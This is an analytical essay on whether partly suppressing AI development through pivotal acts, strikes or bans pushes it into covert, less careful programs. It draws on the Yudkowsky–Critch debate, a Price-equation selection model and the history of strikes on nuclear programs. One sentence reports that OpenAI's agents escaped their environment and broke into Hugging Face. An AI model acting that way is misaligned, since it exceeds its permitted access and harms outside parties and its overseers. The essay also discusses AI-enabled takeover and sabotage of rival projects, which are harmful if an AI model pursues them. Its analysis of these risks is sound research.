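# How partly suppressing AI development can push it into covert and less careful programs

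## What partial suppression of AI development means

Partial suppression of AI development is an attempt to stop rival AI projects that destroys or disables some of them and misses the rest. A government might bomb one data center and never learn of another, or a company might wipe the files of only the competitors it knows about. Displacement occurs when suppressing an activity moves it to other places, methods or people instead of ending it. According to the displacement claim, AI development would move into covert programs, whose owners hide the programs' existence or true purpose from outsiders, and these programs would be less careful than the ones the suppressor had stopped. The opposing view is that secrecy slows a program so much that even partial suppression gains useful time.

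The question of partial suppression comes from a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. Many AI safety researchers fear that an AGI with the wrong goals could kill enormous numbers of people, and they call the work of giving it the right goals alignment. If one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster, a careful developer gains little from its own caution. Some people in the field concluded that the first careful group to build AGI would have to stop everyone else from building it.

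### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave that conclusion its best-known form. He calls the necessary step a pivotal act, meaning a decisive action, usually by a group with very powerful AI, intended to stop others from building dangerous AI. In a written conversation in September 2021, he told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher more hopeful about alignment, that in the best case only a very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years. Somebody would have to "flip the gameboard" during that time, because afterwards too many actors would have code that would destroy the world once someone turned up its intelligence.

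Yudkowsky's usual example is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that spreads through the open air and melts every GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip on which developers train most AI systems. He does not propose to do this, because machines that had to navigate the whole planet without harming anything else would require far more alignment work than another act that he has in mind but does not name. He uses the example because it has about the right power and would cause about the right political shock, and because he can tell an outraged listener that he has no such plan.

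In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act is needed to prevent other developers from building an AI that destroys the world. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. If the powerful developers all hold back, they only delay the point at which weaker ones gain that ability. He adds that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. If someone stopped Facebook AI Research, his usual example of a careless laboratory, an "eager open-source collaborative" might destroy the world a year later. In that case, partial suppression would only delay the disaster and change which developer caused it.

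People disagreed from the start about how much the delay is worth. In an online discussion of the idea that November, someone asked about a nuclear strike on all semiconductor fabs, the factories that make chips. Yudkowsky would not call that pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the fabs, or better algorithms would have let old GPU servers run AGI. The reply, which also assumed the strike would fail in the long run, was that ten years is a lot to someone who expects AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, since it multiplies the time for solving alignment by five to twenty.

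### What a strike can destroy and what outlasts it

The most exposed target is compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it. Analysts total different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Large developers put their chips in data centers, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Chips and buildings can't be copied, so an owner who loses them must buy or make new ones. Even in a chip factory that is already running, a chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product.

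Model weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. Bombing a data center eliminates a model's weights only if no copy exists elsewhere, and companies that worry about ransomware already keep backups off site and off the network.

Research know-how also lasts, though less completely. Published algorithms are stored on countless computers. Much of the rest is in engineers' heads, and it survives a strike on buildings only as long as the engineers stay alive, free and in touch with one another. In the 1960s, American engineers built each F-1 rocket engine by hand, with quirks that nobody wrote down, so the documents alone do not tell a later team how to make one. A scattered AI team would probably lose some unwritten knowledge of this kind, but a team that moved together to a secret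 site would keep nearly all of it.

The essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, about how one might halt the steady improvement of computer chips, separates an attack on research from an attack on production. If research stopped, chips would soon cease to get much better. If research went on but every fab lay in ruins, the knowledge would be "sterile". That is a good argument for aiming at hardware, and it holds for as long as the hardware is really gone. Partial suppression leaves some. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, then works for the survivors, since what a developer can train depends roughly on

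effective compute = chips × algorithmic efficiency.

A developer that loses nine-tenths of its chips in a strike can train the same model as before once its algorithms are ten times as efficient. The surviving chips become more useful every year that research on algorithms continues anywhere in the world.

### Why complete suppression is hard

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky set a demanding standard for success. He wrote that nanomachines would meet it if they melted all the GPU farms and prevented anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, because that would suspend AGI development indefinitely.

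The swarm would have to tell banned chips from ordinary ones. CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, can do much of the same work. One commenter vaguely recalled a paper by Intel researchers in which a farm of CPUs kept up with the GPUs of its day, though he noted that Intel sells CPUs. A limit on computing power, such as 10^15 operations per second per machine, would require defining what counts as one machine. SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of alien life, used the idle time of home computers all over the world, and no single one of them would have looked suspicious. Chip designers would also adapt, perhaps by studying which features the swarm looked for and designing an AI chip that passed for a permitted one.

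Yudkowsky answered that anyone able to melt GPUs everywhere could take further steps to keep AI development suppressed. The same machines could be told to melt other things, or to threaten to. But this would give the group lasting power over the whole world, beyond a single act. Other commenters concluded that governments would treat the group as an enemy, so it would have to be able to defeat every army or the fabs would be rebuilt. Yudkowsky himself said he could not see how a group would realistically get into that position, even if it had solved alignment.

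Software sabotage also faces practical obstacles. Some rivals keep their networks off the internet. They run different operating systems and private versions of standard tools, so an attacker needs many separate exploits and has to use them all at once, before anyone notices. Software also can't reach spare graphics cards that are in storage and not connected to anything.

Nanomachines of this sort do not exist, and these were comments on a thought experiment. But a missile planner or a customs service would have just as much trouble with sorting, finding and adapting. Suppression could also be partial by choice. One participant said that destroying no computers would not slow AI at all and destroying every computer would stop it, but each step toward destroying them all would do more damage to an economy that runs on computers. A suppressor who cares about that damage will leave many computers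 intact, including some it could have found.

### Critch's objection

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against plans for an AGI developer to shut down all the others by force, whether by hacking into competitors' systems and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to attack their hardware, turning the public against them with automated media campaigns, or threatening them until they gave up. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects are allowed to continue after the first safe one, some project will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first developer must therefore stop them itself. He argued that long before it had AGI, a company would have surprising capabilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

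Critch also argued that the intention to attack does harm before anybody acts on it. A group that plans to attack its neighbors will get on badly with them, distrust its own new recruits, and feel pressed to use its power before others can take it away. Its rivals will notice, since staff change jobs and talk. Critch expected the rivals to race harder and to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and he thought that fear would lead to more desperation, more risk-taking and less safety. This bears on displacement because the threat alone makes developers less careful, even if nobody hides and no strike happens.

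Critch favored humanity having ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices for use against an AGI that had leaked onto the internet, but he objected to AGI companies building and using them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he recommended that many people and institutions bring about the change through many acts, which he thought would take more effort to coordinate but be less reckless.

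Most of the replies concerned whether governments would ever act. One commenter pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He wrote that the world had still not banned it, despite plenty of ideas for regulation and plenty of frightening demonstrations. He thought a lone act was several orders of magnitude more likely to happen than a joint one, so the side effects Critch listed hardly mattered. Critch answered that the commenter was judging the act without the years of intention that lead up to it. About a year later, the commenter conceded that he deserved to lose a little credit, since governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI work. Yudkowsky called Critch's emergency capability obviously impossible in real life and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that was far simpler.

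Another reader, under Critch's second post, suggested that perhaps nobody could name a practical strategy without some element far outside respectable politics. *Pivotal acts means something specific* responds to more general doubts, such as the objection that no pivotal act has ever happened. It argues that AGI would be new in history, so the lack of precedent proves little. A commenter on *The AI Action Plan Has Good Marginal Proposals But Terrible Rhetoric*, a discussion of United States policy, wrote that he would move substantially towards thinking pivotal acts the best path if a later Republican party kept to a similar line.

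Only one of the replies really addresses Critch's point about fear. The objection is that developers already have so many reasons to race that a threat of sabotage adds little. If that is right, the threat makes nobody much less careful, and a hidden program may be no more careless than a public one under heavy commercial pressure. Neither Critch nor his critics offered cases to settle the question.

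### The displacement claim in four links

The full claim joins several predictions that people often run together:

1. The programs that are hardest to find survive the suppression.
2. Developers whom the suppressor has hit rebuild in secret.
3. Hidden programs take less care to make their systems safe.
4. One of the hidden programs can reach the lead.

The claim requires a covert program to exist, to take less care, and to be able to reach the lead. The first condition can be met in two ways, because a program can survive suppression or be rebuilt in secret. If, purely for illustration, survival, rebuilding, lower care and reaching the lead each have an independent 50 percent chance, at least one covert program exists in 75 percent of cases, but a covert program that is also careless and takes the lead exists in only about 19 percent (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5). These chances are not actually independent.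 Care takes time, so a hidden program that takes less care may reach the lead sooner.

Nobody in the early debate predicted all at once that a program would survive, work in secret, take less care and remain close to the lead. Yudkowsky's open-source collaborative survives because it is scattered, and it may not be secret. One commenter on Critch's post predicted that countries would rebuild their GPU factories and carry on in a more combative world, but that rebuilding would be open. Critch predicted the loss of care. The idea that a survivor would be close to the lead assumes a field like the one described in *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, an essay from the same debate. It lists competitors including DeepMind, OpenAI, Huawei and China's People's Liberation Army, none of them very far ahead and all within about a factor of ten in computing power. If the leader of such a field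 were stopped, a competitor that was nearly as advanced would take its place.

Secrecy became a more prominent concern when people began to debate laws. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause on AI development would drive some of the work underground unless it covered the whole world. She predicted that illegal laboratories would form inside the pausing countries and rent hardware abroad to escape detection, and that they would presumably care less about safety than legal ones. The researchers least concerned with safety would leave for countries without a pause. Belrose was forecasting the effects of prohibition, not bombing or sabotage, and she gave no worked example. The same worry arises when states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects as a form of deterrence.

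People who favor restrictions do not accept that bans only scatter the work. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Yudkowsky's later book on the subject, answered such an argument by pointing to the many treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Others can grant that some program would hide and still expect it to be slow, because it could not recruit openly or order chips in bulk and could conceal only a limited amount of compute. On that view, the existence of a covert program, even a careless one, is weak evidence against suppression. The suppressor has to compare that program with the developer that would have won without intervention, which might also have been careless and would probably have finished earlier.

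## How a strike selects the programs that survive it

The first link in the displacement claim is that a strike can make the average AI developer less careful even if no developer changes its behavior. This happens if the suppressor finds careful programs more easily than careless ones, because the programs that survive are then less careful on average than the original group. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's average that comes from removing some of its members.

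### The formula

Each program has two numbers between 0 and 1. Its visibility, v, is the chance that the suppressor finds and identifies it. Its caution, s, represents how much effort and delay the developer accepts to make its system safe. Nobody has a real scale for caution, so values of s only rank programs against each other. A third number, d, is the chance that the suppressor destroys a program once it has found it. For simplicity, d is the same for every program.

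The strike destroys a program with probability d × v, so it survives with probability 1 − d × v. Running the same strike many times, each time on the same N programs, would produce a pool of survivors.

1. The average number of survivors per strike is the sum of the survival chances, which is N × (1 − d × mean(v)).
2. The average total caution of those survivors is the sum of each program's caution times its survival chance, which is N × (mean(s) − d × mean(s × v)).
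3. The covariance of caution and visibility, Cov(s, v), equals mean(s × v) − mean(s) × mean(v). It is positive if the more careful programs tend to be the more visible ones, and negative if they tend to be the less visible ones.
4. Dividing the total in step 2 by the number in step 1, and replacing mean(s × v) with mean(s) × mean(v) + Cov(s, v), gives

survivors' mean caution ≈ mean(s) − d × Cov(s, v) / (1 − d × mean(v)).

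Since d and the denominator are both positive, the sign of the covariance determines whether average caution falls or rises. The denominator is the average chance of surviving. A more thorough strike makes it smaller, so the same covariance causes a larger shift in average caution. The result is exact for the pool and approximate for a single strike, because the pool gives more weight to strikes that leave many survivors.

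The suppressor's methods can break the assumption that d is the same for every program. A program under a mountain may be easy to find but hard to destroy. If the suppressor uses threats or legal campaigns, careful developers may be the most likely to give in or obey a court, so careful programs would be removed first even if all programs were equally visible. In general, the selection effect depends on the covariance between caution and a program's overall chance of being stopped.

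### An invented field of four programs

The table describes an imaginary field before and after a strike with d = 1, in which the suppressor destroys everything it finds. Capability is in arbitrary units, and the leader is the most capable program left.

| Program | Capability | Visibility | Caution | Chance of surviving | Chance of leading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open lab | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% |
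| Commercial lab | 90 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10% | 9% |
| State lab | 70 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% | 40.5% |
| Covert military program | 40 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90% | 36.5% |

Mean caution before the strike is 0.5 and mean visibility is 0.6. The covariance is 0.07, so the survivors' mean caution is 0.5 − 0.07 / 0.4 = 0.325. (Averaging over every possible result of a single strike gives about 0.30.)

The leader matters more than the average, since one developer with a dangerous system may be enough to cause a disaster. The state lab leads only if the suppressor destroys both labs ahead of it and misses the state lab. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. The other programs' chances of leading are calculated the same way, and in 4 percent of cases nothing survives. In the remaining cases, the leader's expected caution falls from 0.8 to 0.38 and its expected capability from 100 to 64. The covert military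 program survives most often, but the state lab is slightly more likely to lead because it is fairly hard to find and far ahead of the military program.

The opposing view relies on the drop in capability. The strike leaves a less careful leader that has further to go, and whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly the new leader can make up the missing 36 points. A weaker strike changes caution and capability less. If the suppressor destroys only half of the programs it finds (d = 0.5), the leader's expected caution falls to 0.66 and its capability to 90.

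Reversing the four caution values, so that the open lab has 0.2 and the military program 0.8, makes the covariance −0.07. The same strike then raises the survivors' mean caution from 0.5 to 0.675 and gives the lead to a more careful developer, increasing the leader's caution from 0.2 to 0.62.

The leader's caution can also fall when the covariance is zero. If the caution values are 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, in the order of the table, the survivors' mean caution stays at 0.5. But the leader's expected caution falls from 0.8 to 0.50, because the original leader was unusually careful and most possible replacements were ordinary. So anyone who thinks today's leader is more careful than its competitors has a reason to worry about a partial strike, whether or not hidden programs are less careful than visible ones. If today's leader is unusually careless, the same reasoning favors the strike.

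### The Price equation and survivorship bias

The formula is a special case of the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes in an evolving population. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the common form

mean(w) × Δmean(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is the trait, w is fitness (how much each member contributes to the later population), Δ means "change in", and E is the average over the original members. The covariance term is the part of the change due to selection. The last term covers the rest, including changes in the members' own traits. For a strike, fitness is the chance of surviving, 1 − d × v, and the trait is caution. The covariance term becomes −d × Cov(s, v), and dividing by mean(w) gives the selection formula if no survivor's caution changes. *The Price equation program*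 (2018) gives the general result that the covariance accounts for the whole change in a population if its members' trait values stay fixed.

The Price equation applies to AI programs even though they do not breed. It requires only two groups, a trait value for each member, and a record of which earlier member each later one came from. Price treated selection as separate from reproduction and heredity, and *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) points out that he also applied the concept to collections of lifeless objects.

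The second term covers Critch's argument about fear, because frightened developers would themselves become less careful. If each survivor lowered its caution by 0.1, the survivors' mean in the example would fall further, from 0.325 to 0.225. With the caution values reversed, selection raises the mean by 0.175, so the strike would lower average caution only if survivors lost more than that on average. The two effects need different evidence, though people arguing about displacement often treat them as one. Selection depends on what programs were like before the strike, while the effect of fear depends on how the survivors react.

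Frank discusses a complaint by Nowak and Highfield that the equation is a tautology and can fool people into believing they have built a model. He agrees that it is a tautology but values it for separating selection from everything else. Both points apply to a strike, because the equation identifies the covariance as the quantity to measure, but only measurement can show whether it is positive.

Survivorship bias is the related mistake of judging a whole group by the members that got through some filter. For example, when the worst investment funds close, the average record of the remaining funds improves even though no fund has invested any better, and an investor who looks only at those funds will overrate fund managers in general. Similarly, an observer who finds that the programs surviving a strike are careless might conclude that the strike made them careless, or that AI developers had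 been careless all along. Both conclusions could be false if the strike removed the careful programs.

Observers face a similar selection effect before any strike. They can study only the programs they can see, so nearly all they know about how cautious AI programs are comes from the more visible ones.

### Whether the visible developers are the careful ones

There are decent reasons to expect a positive covariance between a program's care and its visibility. Some kinds of care, such as inviting outside testers, publishing evaluations and reporting incidents to governments, reveal what a company is building and roughly how far along it is. Visibility also brings pressure to take care from customers, courts, journalists and regulators, and a program whose existence is secret escapes most of that pressure.

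The best available grades of caution fit this only loosely. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, seven independent experts graded nine AI companies in six areas of safety on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire averaged 1.83, and the four that did not averaged 0.58.

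The index's scoring partly creates this apparent link between openness and care, because one of its six areas is information sharing, and answering the questionnaire counts toward it. The institute also acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

A bigger difficulty is that openness about safety is a poor measure of how visible a developer is to a suppressor, who would look for power lines, cooling equipment and chip orders. All nine companies are famous, and none could hide that it trains AI models. The index therefore covers developers that vary widely in caution but are nearly equal in visibility, so the covariance between the two is close to zero within this group. Its sign across the whole field depends on programs that nobody has graded, such as secret military ones.

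Even the best visible developers may not be very careful. In the index's existential safety section, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, no company scored above D+ and six of the nine failed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their systems neared a danger limit. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its development.

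If visible developers are not very cautious to begin with, losing them to a strike can't lower average caution much. Suppose that the open and commercial labs in the example each have a caution of only 0.3, and the state and military programs 0.2. Mean caution is then 0.25 before the strike and about 0.21 among the survivors. Someone who thinks the public laboratories are already reckless should not worry much about losing them, and would have more reason to care about the delay.

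The covariance could also be negative. A developer that publishes its model weights is highly visible but has less control over the model, because anyone can strip out its safety training. Careful people also sometimes keep quiet. One commenter on Critch's post said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have a workable plan that it was withholding because the details would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Secrecy also helps companies protect model weights from theft, and the index does not assess how much they spend on that protection because they seldom disclose it.

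If inspectors or defectors revealed that a covert program had stricter containment and testing than the public laboratories had, that would count against the usual assumption that the less careful programs tend to survive. The same would be true if careful laboratories stopped publishing and moved their work to guarded sites while careless ones continued to advertise. Nobody outside government has been able to examine a covert AI program, so the most relevant records come from hidden weapons programs, which have had their own safety failures. Police crackdowns on drug dealing raise a similar question about which dealers stay in business.

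If caution and visibility go together, the reason makes no difference to which programs a strike removes, but it affects what the survivors do next. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) stresses that a covariance does not show what causes what, since either trait may cause the other or a third factor may cause both. For example, a law that requires safety tests and public reports would make developers both more careful and more visible. A laboratory that was careful because of outside scrutiny will become less careful once it hides, while one that was careful because of the people who run it may stay careful.

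### When the suppressor is in the race too

None of the four programs in the example is the suppressor. That fits a government that bombs data centers and has no advanced AI of its own. In the debate about pivotal acts, however, the suppressor usually has the most advanced AI in the world. Suppose the suppressor is a fifth program with capability 110 and caution 0.7. Three things can happen to it after the strike.

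If the suppressor keeps its lead, the leader's caution stays at 0.7 unless the suppressor itself changes. Its margin over the next most capable program grows from 10 points to about 46, and what the surviving programs are like matters only if one of them catches up. One participant in the early debate described his usual plan as delaying AGI by ten years and solving alignment in that time. He expected alignment to be a lot easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still too hard to solve within the lead of about six months he thought OpenAI had.

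The suppressor might still hurry, as Critch warned, for fear of losing its power to competitors. *A pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time* argues that removing every competitor would not necessarily help. It imagines a group of people with artificially enhanced minds who use a limited AI to move themselves into a computer simulation, where they have unlimited time and no outside project can threaten them. The newest and most capable members then discover that the enhancement process has altered their values. The others could vote them out of power if they found out, so the newest members have a reason to persuade everyone to launch a more powerful AI at once, before anyone has properly examined its goals.

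This story is elaborate, and by the essay's own account every added detail makes it less likely. It is meant only to refute the claim that no such path exists. A simpler version in the same essay involves no altered minds. A population decides by a two-thirds vote when to launch its AI, and a majority that is shrinking each year launches early, while it still has the votes. The setting is odd, but a group without rivals can still contain factions that do not want to wait. Someone objected that an act shouldn't count as pivotal if it doesn't buy ample time. The reply cited a standard example of a pivotal act, in which an AI copies fifty researchers into software that runs 10,000 times faster than a human brain. One day outside would give them about 27 years of work, and they might still fail to solve alignment.

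**The suppressor's enemies disable it.** Attacking other countries' property is likely to reveal the attacker, so a suppressor that was hard to find before the strike may be easy to find afterwards. If governments destroy it, the result is the same as in the four-program example, and the leader's expected caution drops from 0.7 to 0.38. If the suppressor had an even chance of keeping its lead, the leader's expected caution would be about 0.54.

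A government could also seize a project instead of destroying it. One participant in the early debate doubted that a small state such as Singapore could protect the group, because larger governments would be very tempted to seize both the AI and the team. The reply was that Singapore would be a much less attractive target for threats if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. A government that did seize the system would gain its full capability of 110, and the world would lose both the delay and whatever caution the original team had.

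Some forms of suppression might provoke less retaliation. One of Critch's commenters suggested AI-written propaganda, which would not necessarily anger governments. Another replied that a campaign powerful enough to work would amount to taking over the world's government, which seemed no easier to do safely.

**The suppressor stands down.** A suppressor that wants nobody to build AGI might stop its own program after the strike. A surviving program then takes the lead, as it does when governments destroy the suppressor, but here the suppressor keeps its staff, know-how and means of attack. It can keep working on alignment, though a hidden developer with little interest in safety may ignore the results.

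The suppressor can also strike again. If each program stays as visible as before and the suppressor gets a fresh chance to find each one, the new leader's expected caution after a second strike is 0.27 and its expected capability is 50. The chance that no program survives rises from 4 to 14 percent. Repeated strikes therefore add more delay, but each one makes it more likely that the remaining leader is the covert military program. These figures leave out any progress between strikes and any attempt by the survivors to hide better. They can't be calculated from the Price equation alone because, as Frank notes, its most abstract form does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection.

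## What attacked nuclear programs did next

The calculation for repeated strikes assumed that survivors stay as easy to find as before. Under the second link of the displacement claim, they should become harder to find, because developers rebuild in secret after a strike. Most historical evidence on this point comes from attacks on nuclear programs.

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or somewhat more highly enriched uranium. Reactors make plutonium as they run. Enrichment plants raise the share of one form of uranium, U-235, from 0.7 percent in nature to about 90 percent, usually by spinning uranium gas in fast machines called centrifuges. A reactor is a large, hot building that many countries have to buy abroad, while centrifuges are small enough to put in a tunnel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, inspects civil nuclear sites to check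 that nobody diverts material to weapons. This is a form of verification, the inspection and measurement that parties to an agreement use to confirm that the others are keeping it.

### Osirak before the strike

In 1969 Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. By 1971 its government was considering a bomb because it feared an Israeli arsenal. It asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975 France agreed to supply Osirak instead, a 70-megawatt research reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water and was poorly suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

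How long an attack on Osirak could delay an Iraqi bomb depended on how fast the reactor could have made enough plutonium for one. The political scientist Dan Reiter collected estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). They don't account for the chance that inspectors would have stopped the work. The times in the first four rows are 5 kilograms of plutonium divided by the reactor's yearly output. A bomb with only 5 kilograms would have been very sophisticated, and Iraq may not have been able to design one.

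| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| An IAEA official | not given | 4 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | not given | 10–30 years |

Reiter doubts that Iraq could have evaded inspection for long. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports, IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have recorded the pool. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, the operators would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used far more fuel than research needed, and France could have stopped deliveries if it noticed.

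Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics thought the inspections could fail. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, saying the building was unsafe. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on site during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started running. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

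### Iraq's hidden program

Three months later, Saddam, by then president, brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. He told Jafar that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and should build it in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while the secret work continued elsewhere, and Iraq encouraged the belief that the raid had ended its nuclear projects.

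France declined to rebuild the reactor, so Iraq turned to enriching uranium instead. It secretly obtained ore from its own mines and from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, and it bought centrifuge technology from West Germany. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to spread the program over many sites and protect them against attack. They learned to hide heat sources from reconnaissance and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving enough of the structure for a quick repair.

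According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Much of what is known about the program from the inside comes from former Iraqi scientists, whose accounts conflict. Critics, including a weapons inspector who had once written an article with him, accused one of these scientists, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating, though others defended him. But Reiter has several sources for the broader point that Saddam became more committed to the program after the attack.

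Iraq's spending produced surprisingly little. By August 1990 the centrifuge project had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant of 1,000. Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. A separate effort used magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. Work on a secret plutonium reactor began in 1985 but never got beyond theoretical studies. Its designers had counted on salvaging pumps and heat exchangers from Osirak. The scientists also had not solved all the problems of the bomb itself, such as the explosive lenses that squeeze its core.

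Iraq was much more successful at hiding its nuclear program than at engineering it. When the United States bombed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, some nuclear sites escaped damage, partly because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors uncovered the extent of the program only after the war, when Iraq had to accept searches as a condition of the ceasefire.

### Whether the strike bought time

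People who count the raid as a success point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, argued that the raid set Saddam back just long enough for the Gulf War and the inspections and sanctions that followed to stop him for good.

Jeremy Tamsett gives the most careful version that Reiter discusses. He argues that the raid forced Iraq from an easy route to a hard one, where it failed for lack of supplies and skill. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Reiter also thinks that inspections would have blocked the easy route anyway, and that bomb design problems would have kept Iraq from building a working weapon until after 1991 even without the attack.

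In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources to conclude that the raid on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Although the program was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer differ about what Iraq was doing before 1981. Reiter treats Osirak as part of an effort to build a bomb and cites Hamza's memoir, which says Saddam ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979. On Reiter's account, the raid led Iraq to hide and expand an existing effort, while on Braut-Hegghammer's it led Iraq to start a weapons program. Reiter also allows that successful inspection at Osirak might eventually have driven Iraq to work in secret without the raid, although he thinks the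 raid made this happen sooner.

Either way, Iraq rebuilt in secret, and the rebuilt program was slow. Even on Pollack's account, the raid alone did not stop Iraq. The delay was useful because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and brought on a war that nobody had planned in 1981. The raid had made him want a bomb more, and if he had waited four more years to invade, he might have had one.

### The wider record

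Another political scientist, Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which one country attacked nuclear facilities or materials in another that had no nuclear weapons. In an earlier statistical study of attacks and serious plans for attacks between 1941 and 2000, he and Sarah Kreps found that a strike is more likely when the two countries have a history of violent conflict or when the country that wants the bomb has a highly authoritarian government. That study identifies which programs governments want to attack, but the individual cases in Fuhrmann's survey are more useful for judging how much the attacks achieved.

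| Attack | Effect |
|---|---|
| Vemork heavy water plant, Norway, 1942 | British raid failed |
| Vemork, November 1943 | Bombing set production back a few months |
| Ferry carrying Vemork's heavy water, 1944 | Saboteurs sank it |
| Osirak, 1980 (by Iran) | Minor damage |
| Osirak, 1981 (by Israel) | Reactor destroyed |
| Bushehr power plant, Iran, from 1984 (by Iraq) | Varying damage to an unfinished plant |
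| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | Heavy damage to some, others missed or unknown |
| Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq, 1993 | Magnetic enrichment significantly curtailed |
| Iraqi weapons sites, 1998 | One plant relevant to centrifuges hit |
| al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Heavy damage; Syria bulldozed the remains |

Several of these attacks hit a program that an earlier attack had already disrupted, and six of the ten came during a larger war. An average delay would mean little, because it would combine a few months of lost heavy water with the destruction of a reactor.

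Fuhrmann also lists attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. He names five programs that had not yet produced a weapon, or were only just doing so: Israel's in 1967, China's in the early 1960s, South Africa's in the 1970s, Pakistan's in the 1980s and North Korea's in the 1990s. All five countries went on to build nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Nobody has shown that any of the four attacked countries (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria) ever had one.

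That is probably the best short argument for suppression, but it overstates what bombing achieved. Governments prefer targets that they can destroy easily. When Israel attacked Iraq and Syria, each country's program depended on a single facility, and neither was close to a bomb. Germany and Iraq later lost wars, and Syria fell into civil war in 2011. Comparing attacked countries with spared ones therefore partly compares weak programs with strong ones, which is another selection effect.

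Nobody has shown that a comparable hidden program followed the attacks on Vemork or al Kibar. Heavy water, a rare form of water that helps certain reactors run, was essential to the German design, and Vemork was the Allies' best guess at the program's main bottleneck. After the failed raid of 1942, Norwegian saboteurs blew up the plant's heavy water cells in February 1943, but production restarted within months. Germany gave up on the plant only after the November bombing, and then lost much of the remaining stock when the ferry sank. The German scientists later moved a small experimental reactor into a cave at Haigerloch, in southern Germany. Although the attacks could make their work harder, they could not make it covert, because it had been a wartime secret from the start.

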